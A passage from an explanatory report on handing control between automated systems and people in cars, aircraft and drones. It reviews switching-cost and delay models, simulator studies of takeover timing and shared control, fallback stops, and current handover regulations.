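Adding an override probability of 0.5 to the fixed cost wouldn't solve this. In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, the automation keeps driving normally after a failed attempt, so the person loses only the fixed cost and one time step. In the example, though, an unfinished transfer leaves the car without a competent driver.

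A delay also limits how many transfers are possible, whereas a switching cost discourages extra transfers without ruling them out. *Optimal stochastic impulse control problem with delay* (2026) studies a system in which each intervention takes effect after a fixed delay, and notes that the number of interventions can't exceed the available time divided by the delay. If each transfer took three seconds, at most six would fit in 20 seconds.

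### A cost that changes with the situation

A switching cost can reproduce the delay in the planning example if it depends on the distance. Charging 24 points with one step left, 12 with two and so on gives the right decision every time. But those charges come from the model that tracks the transfer's progress, and the switching cost was supposed to replace that model.

Investment theory has a general version of this result. Zhang (2015), in *Entry-exit decisions with implementation delay under uncertainty*, considers a firm that decides when to start a project and when to stop it, with a fixed delay before either decision takes effect. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied takeover times.) The paper proves that the problem has the same solution as one without a delay but with adjusted costs. For starting the project, the adjusted cost is

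*K*(*x*) = E[*c*(*X*_δ) + ∫₀^δ *f*(*X*_t) d*t*],

where *x* is the present state, *X*_t the state after time *t*, δ the delay, *f* the profit per unit of time and *c* the ordinary cost of starting. The average is over everything that might happen during the delay. In words, the firm pays the starting cost later and misses the profit it would have made in the meantime.

Suppose a project costs 100 to start and earns its current price minus 10 each year. With a two-year delay, a 5% discount rate and a price that is equally likely to drift up or down, the adjusted cost is about 90 at a price of 10 and 110 at a price of 20. The same delay costs more when the project is profitable.

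For a handover, *f* would be the harm per second that the person could prevent, and *c* the effort of taking over. To calculate *K*, the designer would need to know how long the delay is, where the machine goes during it and how dangerous each position is, which is most of the information needed for a delayed model. The theorem also doesn't transfer directly to a car, because a car's path depends on who is driving, whereas the price in Zhang's model moves the same way whether or not the firm has started. Human delays also vary.

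Even a perfectly chosen switching cost leaves out what can happen during the transfer. The model treats the person as in control as soon as the planner switches, so the planner cannot brake, repeat the warning or withdraw the request during the handover, as it could in the planning example.

Designers might avoid some of this work by learning the costs from experience. *Shared Autonomy*, an undated demonstration summary by Banik and Hovakimyan, describes software that learns the expected cost under each controller from recorded interactions. In preliminary results, the software did better than leaving either controller in charge. If the records included slow takeovers near hazards, the learned costs could include the harm done by delay. Such records are rare, though, and nobody should create them on public roads.

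### Why designers still use switching costs

The simpler model is much faster to solve. Under the linear-quadratic assumptions, a machine with four coordinates needs only two 4 × 4 matrices per step. A planner that divided each coordinate into 100 values would have to evaluate 100 million positions, and more if it also tracked who was in control and how far a transfer had progressed.

The simpler model is also easier to check than a large table of decisions. An engineer can work out *c*/*p* by hand, see why the machine switched and ask whether the costs are reasonable.

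Switching costs also discourage rapid switching back and forth. With the quadrotor's switching costs and *p* = 0.7, the person should take over when human control is better by at least 0.43 (times the squared deviation), but should give control back only when the automation is better by at least 0.5. Between those points, whoever has control keeps it. LazyDAgger also uses separate thresholds for taking and returning control, but its designers had to choose them, whereas here the costs determine them.

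A planner can include both a switching cost and a delay. *Fast Two-Stage Computation of an Index Policy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) does this for problems in which someone divides time among competing projects. It includes a cost for changing projects and a setup delay before work on the new one can begin. In a handover, the cost could represent the person's effort and annoyance, which are much the same wherever the car is, while the delay accounts for the distance the car travels before anyone can steer it away from danger.

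## Who should control the machine while the transfer is under way?

In most cases, the automation should keep control until the person deliberately takes it, and should start making the situation safer while it waits.

A car is driving itself at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway. Roadworks have closed that lane 278 metres ahead, ten seconds away at this speed, and a heavy trailer with a flashing arrow stands at the start of the closure. The automation can brake or pull onto the hard shoulder, but it can't follow the temporary markings into the left lane, so it signals the driver to take over.

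| What the automation does | If the driver is slow | If the driver acts wrongly | If the driver never responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases control with the request | Nobody steers in the meantime | Nothing corrects the mistake | The car leaves its lane or hits the trailer |
| Holds control until the driver acts | The car stays in its lane but gets closer to the trailer | The mistake ends the automation's help | The car hits the trailer unless a fallback starts |
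| Holds control until the driver is ready | As above, plus the time the check takes | The check may stop the mistake, or block a correct move | As above |
| Shifts control gradually | The automation's share may run out too soon | The mistake has only a partial effect at first | Nobody steers once the shift is complete |
| Starts a fallback with the request | The car is slower, with more time left | The driver's manoeuvre may conflict with the car's | The car stops short of the trailer |

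### Releasing or holding control

If the automation gives up control as soon as it requests a takeover, the car may soon leave its lane. A car pointing one degree to the left at that moment drifts sideways at almost half a metre per second. In a 3.75-metre lane, a car of ordinary width has just under a metre to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after about two seconds. The average takeover time in the experiments described earlier was 2.7 seconds. Giving up control immediately makes sense only when the automation's steering has become dangerous.

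Keeping the automation in control until the driver acts closes this gap, but the designer then has to decide what counts as acting. In one set-up in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study, the automation lost all authority over the steering whenever the driver applied a torque above 0.2 newton metres. At the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, that takes about as much force as holding up a 100-gram bar of chocolate, so a knee or a sleeve could do it by accident. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, worked through five kinds of breakdown with small groups of experts and concluded that preventing accidental contact with the controls from ending automated driving should be a high priority.

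Control can also return to the automation by accident. In the same simulator set-up, the automation resumed control once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second. Holding the wheel on a straight road can take almost no torque, so a driver who had just steered around the trailer might relax and, a second later, hand back control without knowing it. Conversely, a driver might brake, which switches the automation off, and assume that the car is still steering itself. A distinct signal for each change would help, as would a rule that the automation resumes only when the driver asks it to.

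A higher threshold would prevent some accidental takeovers, but it would also delay deliberate ones. If the system requires half a second of steady pressure, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres before the driver has control. A driver who has to push hard against the automation may also swerve when the resistance disappears. Counts of accidental takeovers on real roads are hard to find, so choosing the threshold is partly guesswork.

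### Waiting until the driver is ready

A stricter design would wait for evidence that the driver is ready, such as looking at the road and steering sensibly for a second. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) tested takeovers with 26 participants in an automated vehicle. It distinguishes the share of control the car allows the driver from the share the driver takes. A car that measures both can respond to a light touch without giving up all control.

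A readiness check could stop a panicked swerve, but it also delays drivers who are responding correctly. With the delays assumed in the deadline example (a median of three seconds and a log-standard deviation of 0.5), a one-second check would raise the share of late drivers from 0.8% to 1.4% if they had ten seconds, and from 15% to 28% if they had five. The check therefore suits planned handovers better than emergencies.

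The check could also lock out a driver who notices a problem the car hasn't detected, like the driver in SAE International's example who feels a tyre burst. A firm, sustained input should probably override the check.

### Calling the pilot before the autopilot runs out of room

Failing automation can make matters worse if it keeps control for too long. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested when an autopilot should alert the pilot after a fault. Participants sat at a desktop simulator and watched as the autopilot steered a dot, representing the aircraft's nose, to keep it inside a moving circle. Then a fault made the simulated aircraft slower to respond, and an alarm signaled the participant to take over with a joystick.

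The alarm sounded immediately, late, or when the remaining control margin started to change abnormally. The margin for one control is

*m* = 1 − |*u*| / *u*ₘₐₓ,

where *u* is how hard the autopilot is using the control and *u*ₘₐₓ is the limit. At *m* = 0 the autopilot has nothing left. The trigger compares how fast the margin is changing with normal flight, and responds when the smoothed difference reaches three standard deviations. An alarm of this kind might have helped the crew of the Boeing 747SP described earlier, whose autopilot compensated for a lost engine until it reached its limit.

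Eraslan and colleagues measured how smooth each transfer was by taking the typical tracking error in the ten seconds after the fault and subtracting the error in the ten seconds before it. A lower score means a smoother transfer.

| Fault | Alarm | Participant took over | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | Late | 6.6 s after the fault | 216 |
| Harsh | Immediate | 1.0 s | 82 |
| Harsh | Triggered by margin | 2.1 s | 26 |
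| Mild | Late | 11.1 s | 196 |
| Mild | Immediate | 1.0 s | 209 |
| Mild | Triggered by margin | 7.2 s | 203 |

After the harsh fault, the margin-triggered alarm gave by far the smoothest result. The researchers conclude that pilots shouldn't take over too late, but may not need to take over at once. After the mild fault, timing made no clear difference.

However, the ten seconds start at the fault, not at the takeover. When the alarm came late after the harsh fault, the failing autopilot was flying for two thirds of that time. When the alarm came late after the mild fault, the participant took over after the ten seconds had ended, so that score doesn't include the transfer. The measure therefore partly reflects how long the failing autopilot stayed in control and how badly it flew.

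That can't explain why the margin-triggered alarm did better than the immediate one, since it left the autopilot in control for a second longer. Perhaps participants who heard the alarm at the instant of the fault couldn't yet see anything to correct. The advantage faded, though. From the harsh fault to the end of the run, the average tracking error was 348 with the margin-triggered alarm and 354 with the immediate one, a difference well within the margin of error. With the autopilot alone, the average was 478.

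Fifteen people, only one of them a pilot, took the harsh test, and three took the mild one. They responded within about a second of the alarm, probably because they were watching the screen and waiting for it. The results support calling a pilot before the autopilot runs out of room, but they don't show how long a busy pilot would need.

### Shifting control gradually

A gradual transfer should avoid both the gap and the jolt of a sudden one. Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, compared several ways of passing the steering to a driver over five seconds, in simulated lane changes at 120 km/h. The driver's share, *α*, could jump straight from 0 to 1, rise along various curves or stay at one half. Their own adaptive rule is

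*α* = 1 − min(0.5 + *k*₁|*e*| + *k*₂|*θ*|, 1),

where *e* is the car's distance from the planned path, *θ* is the error in its heading, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. The further the car strays, the more the automation helps. Unlike in simple blending, *α* doesn't mix the two steering commands directly but sets how strongly each side tries to correct the car's errors.

In a double lane change, the sudden transfer did worst, equal sharing had about 11% less total error, and the adaptive rule did best. But the sudden transfer gave the driver full control before the manoeuvre began and no help during it. The error score also includes the driver's steering effort, which almost any help would reduce. The comparison therefore mainly shows that some help is better than none.

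The adaptive rule also includes an abrupt change. The driver's share can't exceed one half until the five seconds are over, when it jumps to 1. If the car is far off course at that moment, the share could jump from nearly 0 to 1.

The rule also compares the driver's steering with the automation's planned path. In the lane-closure example, that path might use the hard shoulder while the driver correctly moves left. The rule would classify the driver as in difficulty, and the automation would steer harder against them. The study couldn't have revealed this problem because the driver and the automation always followed the same path. Its drivers were mathematical models based on ten people's steering, and Shehmar and colleagues have yet to test the takeover on real people.

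*Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulator test of a shared-control takeover with 32 people. Shared control improved safety overall. But when the takeover was urgent because another vehicle had braked suddenly, it increased the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it more mentally demanding. The slowest and most confused drivers matter most when there is a deadline, so an improvement in the average isn't enough to recommend shared control for emergencies.

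An operator and a robot can also share control indefinitely, without a full transfer. In *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency*, Abou Allaban, Dimitrov and Padır (2018) combined an operator's commands with a ground robot's own navigation over a link that delayed the commands by 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. All 14 volunteers reached the goal without a collision, and took about as long as they did under manual control. Some felt the robot resisting when they preferred a different route, because the operator's share of control shrank as the two commands diverged. On a ten-point scale, the volunteers rated their frustration at 4.4 on average and their feeling of control at 6.6, with wide variation. This resistance may be acceptable in a robot moving at one metre per second, but a driver with a few seconds to pass a trailer doesn't have time to struggle against the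 car.

### When the average of two safe actions is a crash

Blending commands can fail even when either command would be safe on its own. Suppose the driver steers left for the open lane while the automation steers right for the hard shoulder. Either would avoid the trailer, but if the two commands are weighted equally, the car goes straight into it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) raised this objection to averaging commands in general.

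The objection applies only when something dangerous lies between the two choices. If the driver and the automation steer slightly differently along an empty lane, any path between theirs is usually safe too.

Trautman's solution is to choose a single path that is both safe and close to what the person wants. In a simplified version, each path gets a score, which is the automation's rating of the path multiplied by

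exp[−(*h* − *x*)² / 2*g*],

where *h* is the position the driver is steering for, *x* is the position the path leads to, and *g* sets how much disagreement the system tolerates.

Suppose the automation rates the hard shoulder at 0.9, the left lane at 0.1 because it can't detect the markings, and the closed lane at 0, so the car never aims for the trailer. The hard shoulder and the left lane are each 3.75 metres from the centre of the closed lane, and *g* is 9 square metres. If the driver steers for the left lane, its score stays at 0.1 and the hard shoulder's falls to 0.04, so the car goes left. If the driver freezes and holds the wheel straight, both scores fall by the same proportion, and the car takes the hard shoulder.

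Trautman also proves that ordinary blending is a special case of this method. If the automation's ratings form a single bell curve around one preferred path, the best-scoring path is the weighted average. Averaging fails when the choice is between left and right because a single bell curve can't represent both options. The full method can fail too. If the automation wrongly rates the left lane at 0, the driver can never use it.

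Another common solution, which *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) mentions alongside blending, is to treat shared control as a constrained optimisation problem. For example, the software could find the command closest to the driver's that keeps the car clear of the trailer.

*Diffusion-SAFE* offers a third solution, for transfers from a driver to the automation. One model makes 15 predictions of the driver's next three seconds, and a transfer starts if more than half of them leave the track or hit an obstacle. The software then adds random noise to the driver's predicted plan. A second model, trained on expert driving, removes the noise in steps, and each step also pushes the plan towards safe ground. More noise leaves less of the driver's plan, until at the maximum none of it remains and the automation is in full control. The noise starts at 30% of the maximum and rises with each new plan. In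 one example, the whole transfer took about 0.8 seconds.

| Method | Successful transfers | Average change in command per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, simulation | 93.0% | 0.08 |
| Full method, small real race car | 87.0% | 0.10 |
| Without the push towards safe ground, simulation | 84.0% | 0.09 |
| Sudden switch, simulation | 89.0% | 0.52 |
| Simple blending, simulation | 76.0% | 0.23 |

A transfer succeeded if the car stayed on the track and clear of obstacles until the automation had full control. The full method's main advantage over a sudden switch is smoothness. The difference of four percentage points in success rates could easily be chance if the rates come from about 200 trials, the number used in another test in the paper.

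Simple blending was clearly worse, but this result doesn't cleanly test the objection about averages. A transfer starts only when the driver's plan looks unsafe, so in many runs blending was probably mixing a bad plan with a good one. In those runs, the driver's share of control was a hazard, which would explain why even a sudden switch did better.

Gradual transfer caused some failures in the full method too, because the corrections were too weak when the driver's plan was far off the track and the noise was still low. The main cause of failure was late triggering, and sensing delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds made this worse on the real car. That car ran on a mapped indoor track with 13 cameras measuring its position. The automation could also drive competently from the start, so these results are weak evidence about transfers to a person who has just looked up.

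### Braking while waiting

If the driver never responds, only a fallback manoeuvre helps, and the car can start one before it is clear whether it will be needed. Suppose the car in the example brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from the moment of the request. After three seconds it has slowed to 78 km/h and is 203 metres from the trailer. A driver who takes over then has 9.3 seconds left at that speed, instead of the seven they would have had without braking. If nobody takes over, the car stops 85 metres short of the trailer.

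The car could instead hold its speed for 5.3 seconds and then brake at 3 m/s², stopping about two metres before the trailer. This avoids disrupting the traffic behind when the driver responds quickly, but it gives drivers who respond slowly less time and leaves no margin for a wet road.

Braking in the lane also leaves both ways around the trailer open. An early swerve towards the hard shoulder would conflict with a driver who is about to move left, so it makes sense to brake first and choose a side as late as is safe.

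### Is the stopped state safe?

The minimal risk condition at the end of a fallback can still be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin describe it as the least risky state available at the time. A stop on a hard shoulder is usually acceptable for a while, but one in a motorway lane usually isn't.

A vehicle also has to sense the area where it is stopping. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called "minimal risk", even if it happens to end well. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) gives the example of a driverless roadworks vehicle with a mode called Safe Halt. The vehicle doesn't sense its surroundings in this mode, so it could enter the next lane in front of a convoy of trucks. The analysis also lists an unintended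 switch into Safe Halt as a hazard.

Stopped vehicles can endanger people who were never near the problem that made them stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 reports of trouble with driverless vehicles, many of which involved stopping. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, another car in Austin reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew on its way to the scene. The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco caused similar trouble. These reports show that a stop can do harm, but not how often, because people don't report stops that prevent a crash without blocking anyone.

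A stop therefore has its own time limit. As an invented example, suppose that stopping in the lane carries an immediate 1% chance of a crash, plus 0.02% for each second the car stands there. If carrying on would end in a crash 10% of the time, stopping is safer only if someone moves the car within seven and a half minutes. On a hard shoulder, where the risk per second might be a tenth as high, the limit would be 75 minutes. The same reasoning applies to a hovering drone, which uses up its battery and may still be in another aircraft's path.

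Moving the car again is risky too. According to Kröger and Brettin, a remote operator who tries to bring a damaged car from a motorway lane to the hard shoulder might lose the connection halfway. The car might also swerve into a faster lane, or surprise drivers who expected it to stay still. The operator may therefore find it unacceptable either to leave the car in the lane or to move it.

Better planning could prevent some of these situations. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose that the car simulate the consequences of its decisions in advance to find situations it can't handle. It could then warn the driver sooner or change its plan to avoid a handover. This suits roadworks, which stay in one place. A car that learned about the closure a kilometre ahead would have 36 seconds at 100 km/h instead of ten.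 Planning wouldn't help with a sudden fault that the car can't predict, and the paper describes a system and a planned driving-simulator study but reports no results.

Kröger and Brettin suggest a stricter rule, that a car shouldn't drive itself where its fallback would end in an unacceptable state, even if it can handle the road. On a motorway, that could mean returning control to the driver before the hard shoulder ends. The drawback is that the car could drive itself on fewer roads and drivers would face more handovers, though these would come with plenty of warning and somewhere safe to stop.

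## What do current rules require of handovers in cars and drones?

Few rules for cars or drones specify how many seconds a person must have to take control. The clearest exception is the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers cars that keep their own lane on motorway-type roads. It normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. Most other rules require "sufficient" time or let the manufacturer decide how long.

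The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Time for the person | If the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since 2021, current series since January 2023 | Normally at least 10 s | The car stops |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force | Depends on the manufacturer's safety case | The car moves to a lower-risk state |
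| SAE J3016 | Voluntary standard, 2021 edition | "Several seconds" at Level 3 | Depends on the design at Level 3; the car must reach a stable stop at Level 4 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in May 2024, implementation planned for 2027 | Long enough to take over, with no number in the Act | The car must deal with the situation safely |
| California's driverless-vehicle rules | Approved in April 2026 | 30 s, for calls from emergency officials | The state can restrict the fleet |
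| EU drone rules | In use since the end of 2020 | 3 or 5 s for the command link, in guidance | The drone recovers the link or ends the flight predictably |
| US Part 107 (small drones) | In force since 2016 | No number | The drone must not create an undue hazard |
| US Part 108 (drones beyond the pilot's sight) | Proposed in August 2025, still under review | The drone would do most of the avoiding | The drone would follow a planned response |

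### Ten seconds on the motorway

Regulation No. 157 originally allowed automated driving only up to 60 km/h. The series of amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres (the regulation's term for the car's fallback), according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

A takeover request under this regulation is called a "transition demand". It starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the car must make it more insistent within four seconds. The car keeps driving during the demand and may slow down, but it shouldn't stop unless the situation requires it. UNECE also requires the car to switch off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else. This doesn't affect a handheld phone, and holding a device is one of the things that slows takeovers most.

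To complete the transfer, the driver must touch the wheel and the car must confirm that they are attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. If the driver hasn't taken over after ten seconds or more, the car starts the minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can still take control while the car slows.

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to send the demand early enough to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop. A car that holds its speed for those ten seconds therefore has to send the demand at least 524 metres before the event.

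Roadworks that the car didn't know about count as an unplanned event, and the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects them. In the earlier lane-closure example, the trailer is 278 metres away at that moment, so a car that drove on for ten seconds at 100 km/h would hit it. To prevent this, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve at once, whatever the driver is doing, when only braking harder than 5 m/s² would avoid a collision. Here that point comes 77 metres from the trailer, a little over seven seconds after the request. The car may also skip the wait after a severe failure. Drivers therefore can't count on getting the full ten seconds that the car usually waits before stopping.

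The regulation's ten seconds falls within the 5 to 15 seconds recommended by the studies described earlier. With the delays assumed in the deadline example, fewer than 1% of drivers would make no input within ten seconds, but about 8% would have less than four seconds left for the manoeuvre. For the slowest drivers, the regulation requires the car to stop. Its approval tests check what the car does when a driver doesn't respond, but don't measure how long a sample of drivers takes to respond.

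### New UN rules without a stopwatch

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The regulations come in two parallel texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Regulation No. 185 suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

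Neither text changes what a driver can rely on yet. The United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to No. 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The global regulation applies in a country only once that country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the United States can adopt all or part of it, or give written notice that it can't.

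The new rules separate features that need a "fallback user", who must take over when asked, from features that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle-security company, a feature that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a controlled, safer state.

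According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on pass/fail tests. A safety case is the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe. This approach can handle very different designs and could allow an adaptive time budget, which a fixed number would make pointless. But it also lets the manufacturer decide how much evidence about human delay is enough.

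The rules call for "sufficient" testing of the fallback response, but the accompanying guidance on what that means is in dispute. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed explaining "sufficient" in terms of the range of tests, with the manufacturer justifying its choice of scenarios. The proposal removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

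Small tests can miss drivers who respond late. If 12 people all take over in time, the true share of late drivers could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a share above 10.3%, the break-even point in the deadline example, takes 28 people with no late responses, and ruling out a share above 1% takes about 300. Testing many scenarios doesn't make up for having too few people, and even 300 rested volunteers on an empty test track wouldn't show how often tired drivers or drivers in traffic respond late.

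The drafters also disagreed about fallbacks. GlobalAutoRegs reports that SAE International objected to draft guidance allowing a lower standard for one kind of feature, and proposed that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it. Another proposal removed an explanation of how the two kinds would differ because the group had "not fully explored" the differences. The group expects at least two more rounds of amendments.

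### Who is responsible during the transfer?

SAE's levels define how driving tasks are divided between the driver and the car, but not who is legally at fault. Whether a Level 3 driver breaks the law by missing a request to take over depends on the country.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for the way an authorised car drives while it is driving itself. The company behind the system is responsible for that instead. The user keeps other duties, such as having insurance and staying fit to drive.

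A transition demand starts a period in which the car must continue to drive safely. The user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to take over. The user becomes responsible for the driving when they take control, or when the period ends without a response. The car must still deal safely with a user who does nothing, so a user who fails to respond can lose their legal protection without relieving the manufacturer of its duty.

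This creates an odd incentive to delay taking the wheel. If the period is ten seconds, a user who takes over after two seconds loses the immunity eight seconds earlier than one who waits. Yet the user may need several seconds after the first input to bring the car under safe control. A court can consider how little time the driver had, but legal responsibility can still transfer before the driver has safe control.

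Before the Act, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales concluded that the user should have no duty to respond without a transition demand. They had compared several approaches. SAE expects the person to notice a failure such as a burst tyre. German law requires drivers to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the automation can no longer drive properly. France and Australia had considered a duty to respond to emergency vehicles.

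The commissions' answer fits the evidence better than the German one. A person who may legally watch a film can't be relied on to notice a siren or a strange vibration. The drawback is that the automation must then handle these events itself or recognise them early enough to request a handover. Users may still step in, and the commissions also considered how to prevent dangerous interventions.

Most of these rules aren't in force yet. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government intends to implement the Act in 2027. Restrictions on marketing driver assistance as self-driving are due to start on 7 January. They address the related danger that drivers of a Level 2 car may believe they have the freedom of a user-in-charge.

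The Act leaves the length of the transition period to later requirements, as does the definition in *Fallback user* (2023) from BSI, Britain's national standards body. Under that definition, the person must be able to intervene within a time "appropriate" for the activities that the car allows. This is sensible, since someone listening to music should be ready sooner than someone typing on a laptop. But it does not specify whether the time has to suit the average person or the slowest one in a hundred.

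### A deadline for remote helpers

Rules for remote operators concentrate on who they are and what companies must report. The UN drafters struggled even to settle the terms. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to treat "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as the same thing. Both would mean support for a decision, such as which way to go, while the car continues to do all the driving. The proposal describes this as a developing area. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another accepted change leaves manufacturers with no guidance on how to report that a car needed remote help to get through a situation.

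In the United States, Senator Markey's office found no federal limit on the delay in remote assistance. The global regulation could eventually lead to federal rules. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the reporting requirements need more detail. It wants each incident report to state whether the system asked a person to intervene, whether it started a fallback and whether a remote operator took part. It also wants the number of miles driven to be reported. These records would make it possible to compare handovers across companies, but identifying slow handovers would also require the time of each request and response.

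California has gone further. Its Department of Motor Vehicles approved new rules on 28 April 2026 that include licence and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Companies must report more about vehicles that become immobilised. The department can also limit a fleet's size or where it operates, so it could cap the number of cars after another mass stoppage.

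The rules also require companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to Zhou (2026) in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* reports that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. These measures would have helped in the San Francisco power cut.

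But the 30-second limit applies to calls from people, not to cars' requests for help. A company could answer the fire department on time while hundreds of cars wait for an operator, and answering a call doesn't by itself move the car.

Extending the same limit to the cars would be difficult because waits grow quickly as requests increase. With the ten operators from the earlier queueing example and 16 requests a minute, about 5% of cars would wait longer than 30 seconds. At 18 requests a minute the share would be 25%, and at 19 it would be 50%. A useful rule would have to specify the load at which the company must meet the limit, including a citywide failure in which most of the cars send requests at once. Neither UN regulation sets such a test. Under No. 185, the safety case might cover this only if the manufacturer or the approval authority thinks to include it.

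### Drones: rules for the link and rules for the pilot

Drone rules mostly avoid a timed handover by keeping the drone where its pilot can see it. Under Part 107, the US rule for small drones, the pilot must normally keep the aircraft in sight and give way to all other aircraft. The pilot must also make sure the drone won't create an undue hazard if control fails for any reason. The rule allows automatic avoidance systems but doesn't require them, and the pilot must still be able to direct the drone.

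The EU's "open" category, for low-risk flights, works similarly. The pilot must watch the sky and end the flight if it endangers another aircraft. Drones in several of the EU's standard classes must have a reliable way to recover a lost link or end the flight with as little danger to others as possible. Under EU law, an operation is "autonomous" only if the pilot can't intervene, and such operations aren't allowed in the open category. A drone in this category may therefore avoid another aircraft by itself, as long as its pilot can still override it.

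For flights beyond the pilot's sight, EU operators usually apply for permission through a standard risk assessment. Its guidance is that a drone should begin to carry out a command within five seconds of the pilot giving it if the risk of meeting other aircraft is low. In that case, the drone should also be able to descend to a safe height, close to the treetops, in less than a minute. If the risk is moderate, the limit for beginning to carry out a command is three seconds.

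These limits cover the link's delay but not the operator's response time. If the link takes five seconds and the operator takes eight, as Guendel and colleagues' simulated pilots did when responding to urgent alerts, the drone would start to move about 13 seconds after the alert. Under the guidance for moderate risk, operators should assess whether the controls and displays could prevent a timely decision, but the guidance doesn't define "timely" in seconds.

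In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Instead of a pilot at the controls, a person would supervise a highly automated drone, with few means of steering it by hand. The drone would have to detect and avoid other aircraft, so in practice it could not wait for a person to choose each manoeuvre.

The FAA's proposed rules on which aircraft a drone must avoid are still in dispute. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule* reports that the FAA reopened the proposal for comments until 11 February 2026, mainly on right of way and on detecting and avoiding traffic. NBAA, which represents business aviation, reports that its members were particularly worried about drones having a presumed right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. If such an aircraft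 flies towards a drone, its pilot would have to spot something very small in time to turn. The pilot would have little time to act, as in a short-notice takeover, but would get no takeover request.

Two-way electronic position sharing might remove much of this problem. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that the FAA considers existing technology too limited for this and plans to write performance standards for a replacement, but hasn't identified specific actions such as assigning clear roles. The final Part 108 rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

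### Should the law keep a person as the fallback?

Supporters of a human fallback can point to things that automation still misses, such as the mechanical faults mentioned earlier or an out-of-date map. They can also argue that a human driver is easier to hold accountable. Traffic law is written for a licensed person who knows the rules, can explain a decision and has something to lose. A manufacturer may have written the relevant code years earlier in another country, and a court may struggle to decide which employee was careless.

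The opposing argument is that a legal duty doesn't make an inattentive driver take over any faster. Holding drivers responsible may even make the system less safe, because it gives the manufacturer less reason to build a fallback that works without the driver.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 supports parts of both arguments. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her, and its alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, too late for anyone to respond. Uber's system had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. But the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone when she was supposed to be watching the road, and investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.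 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

Vasquez had a duty to supervise constantly, like the driver of a Level 2 car. Regulators are now extending that duty to drivers of more capable systems. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let assisted cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, including hands-free on motorways, while the driver remains responsible throughout. ETSC, a European road-safety group, calls the technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a driver whose car has overtaken well many times has little reason to check the mirrors the next time. A Level 3 driver at least gets a signal to take over and, on the motorway, usually has ten seconds to do so.

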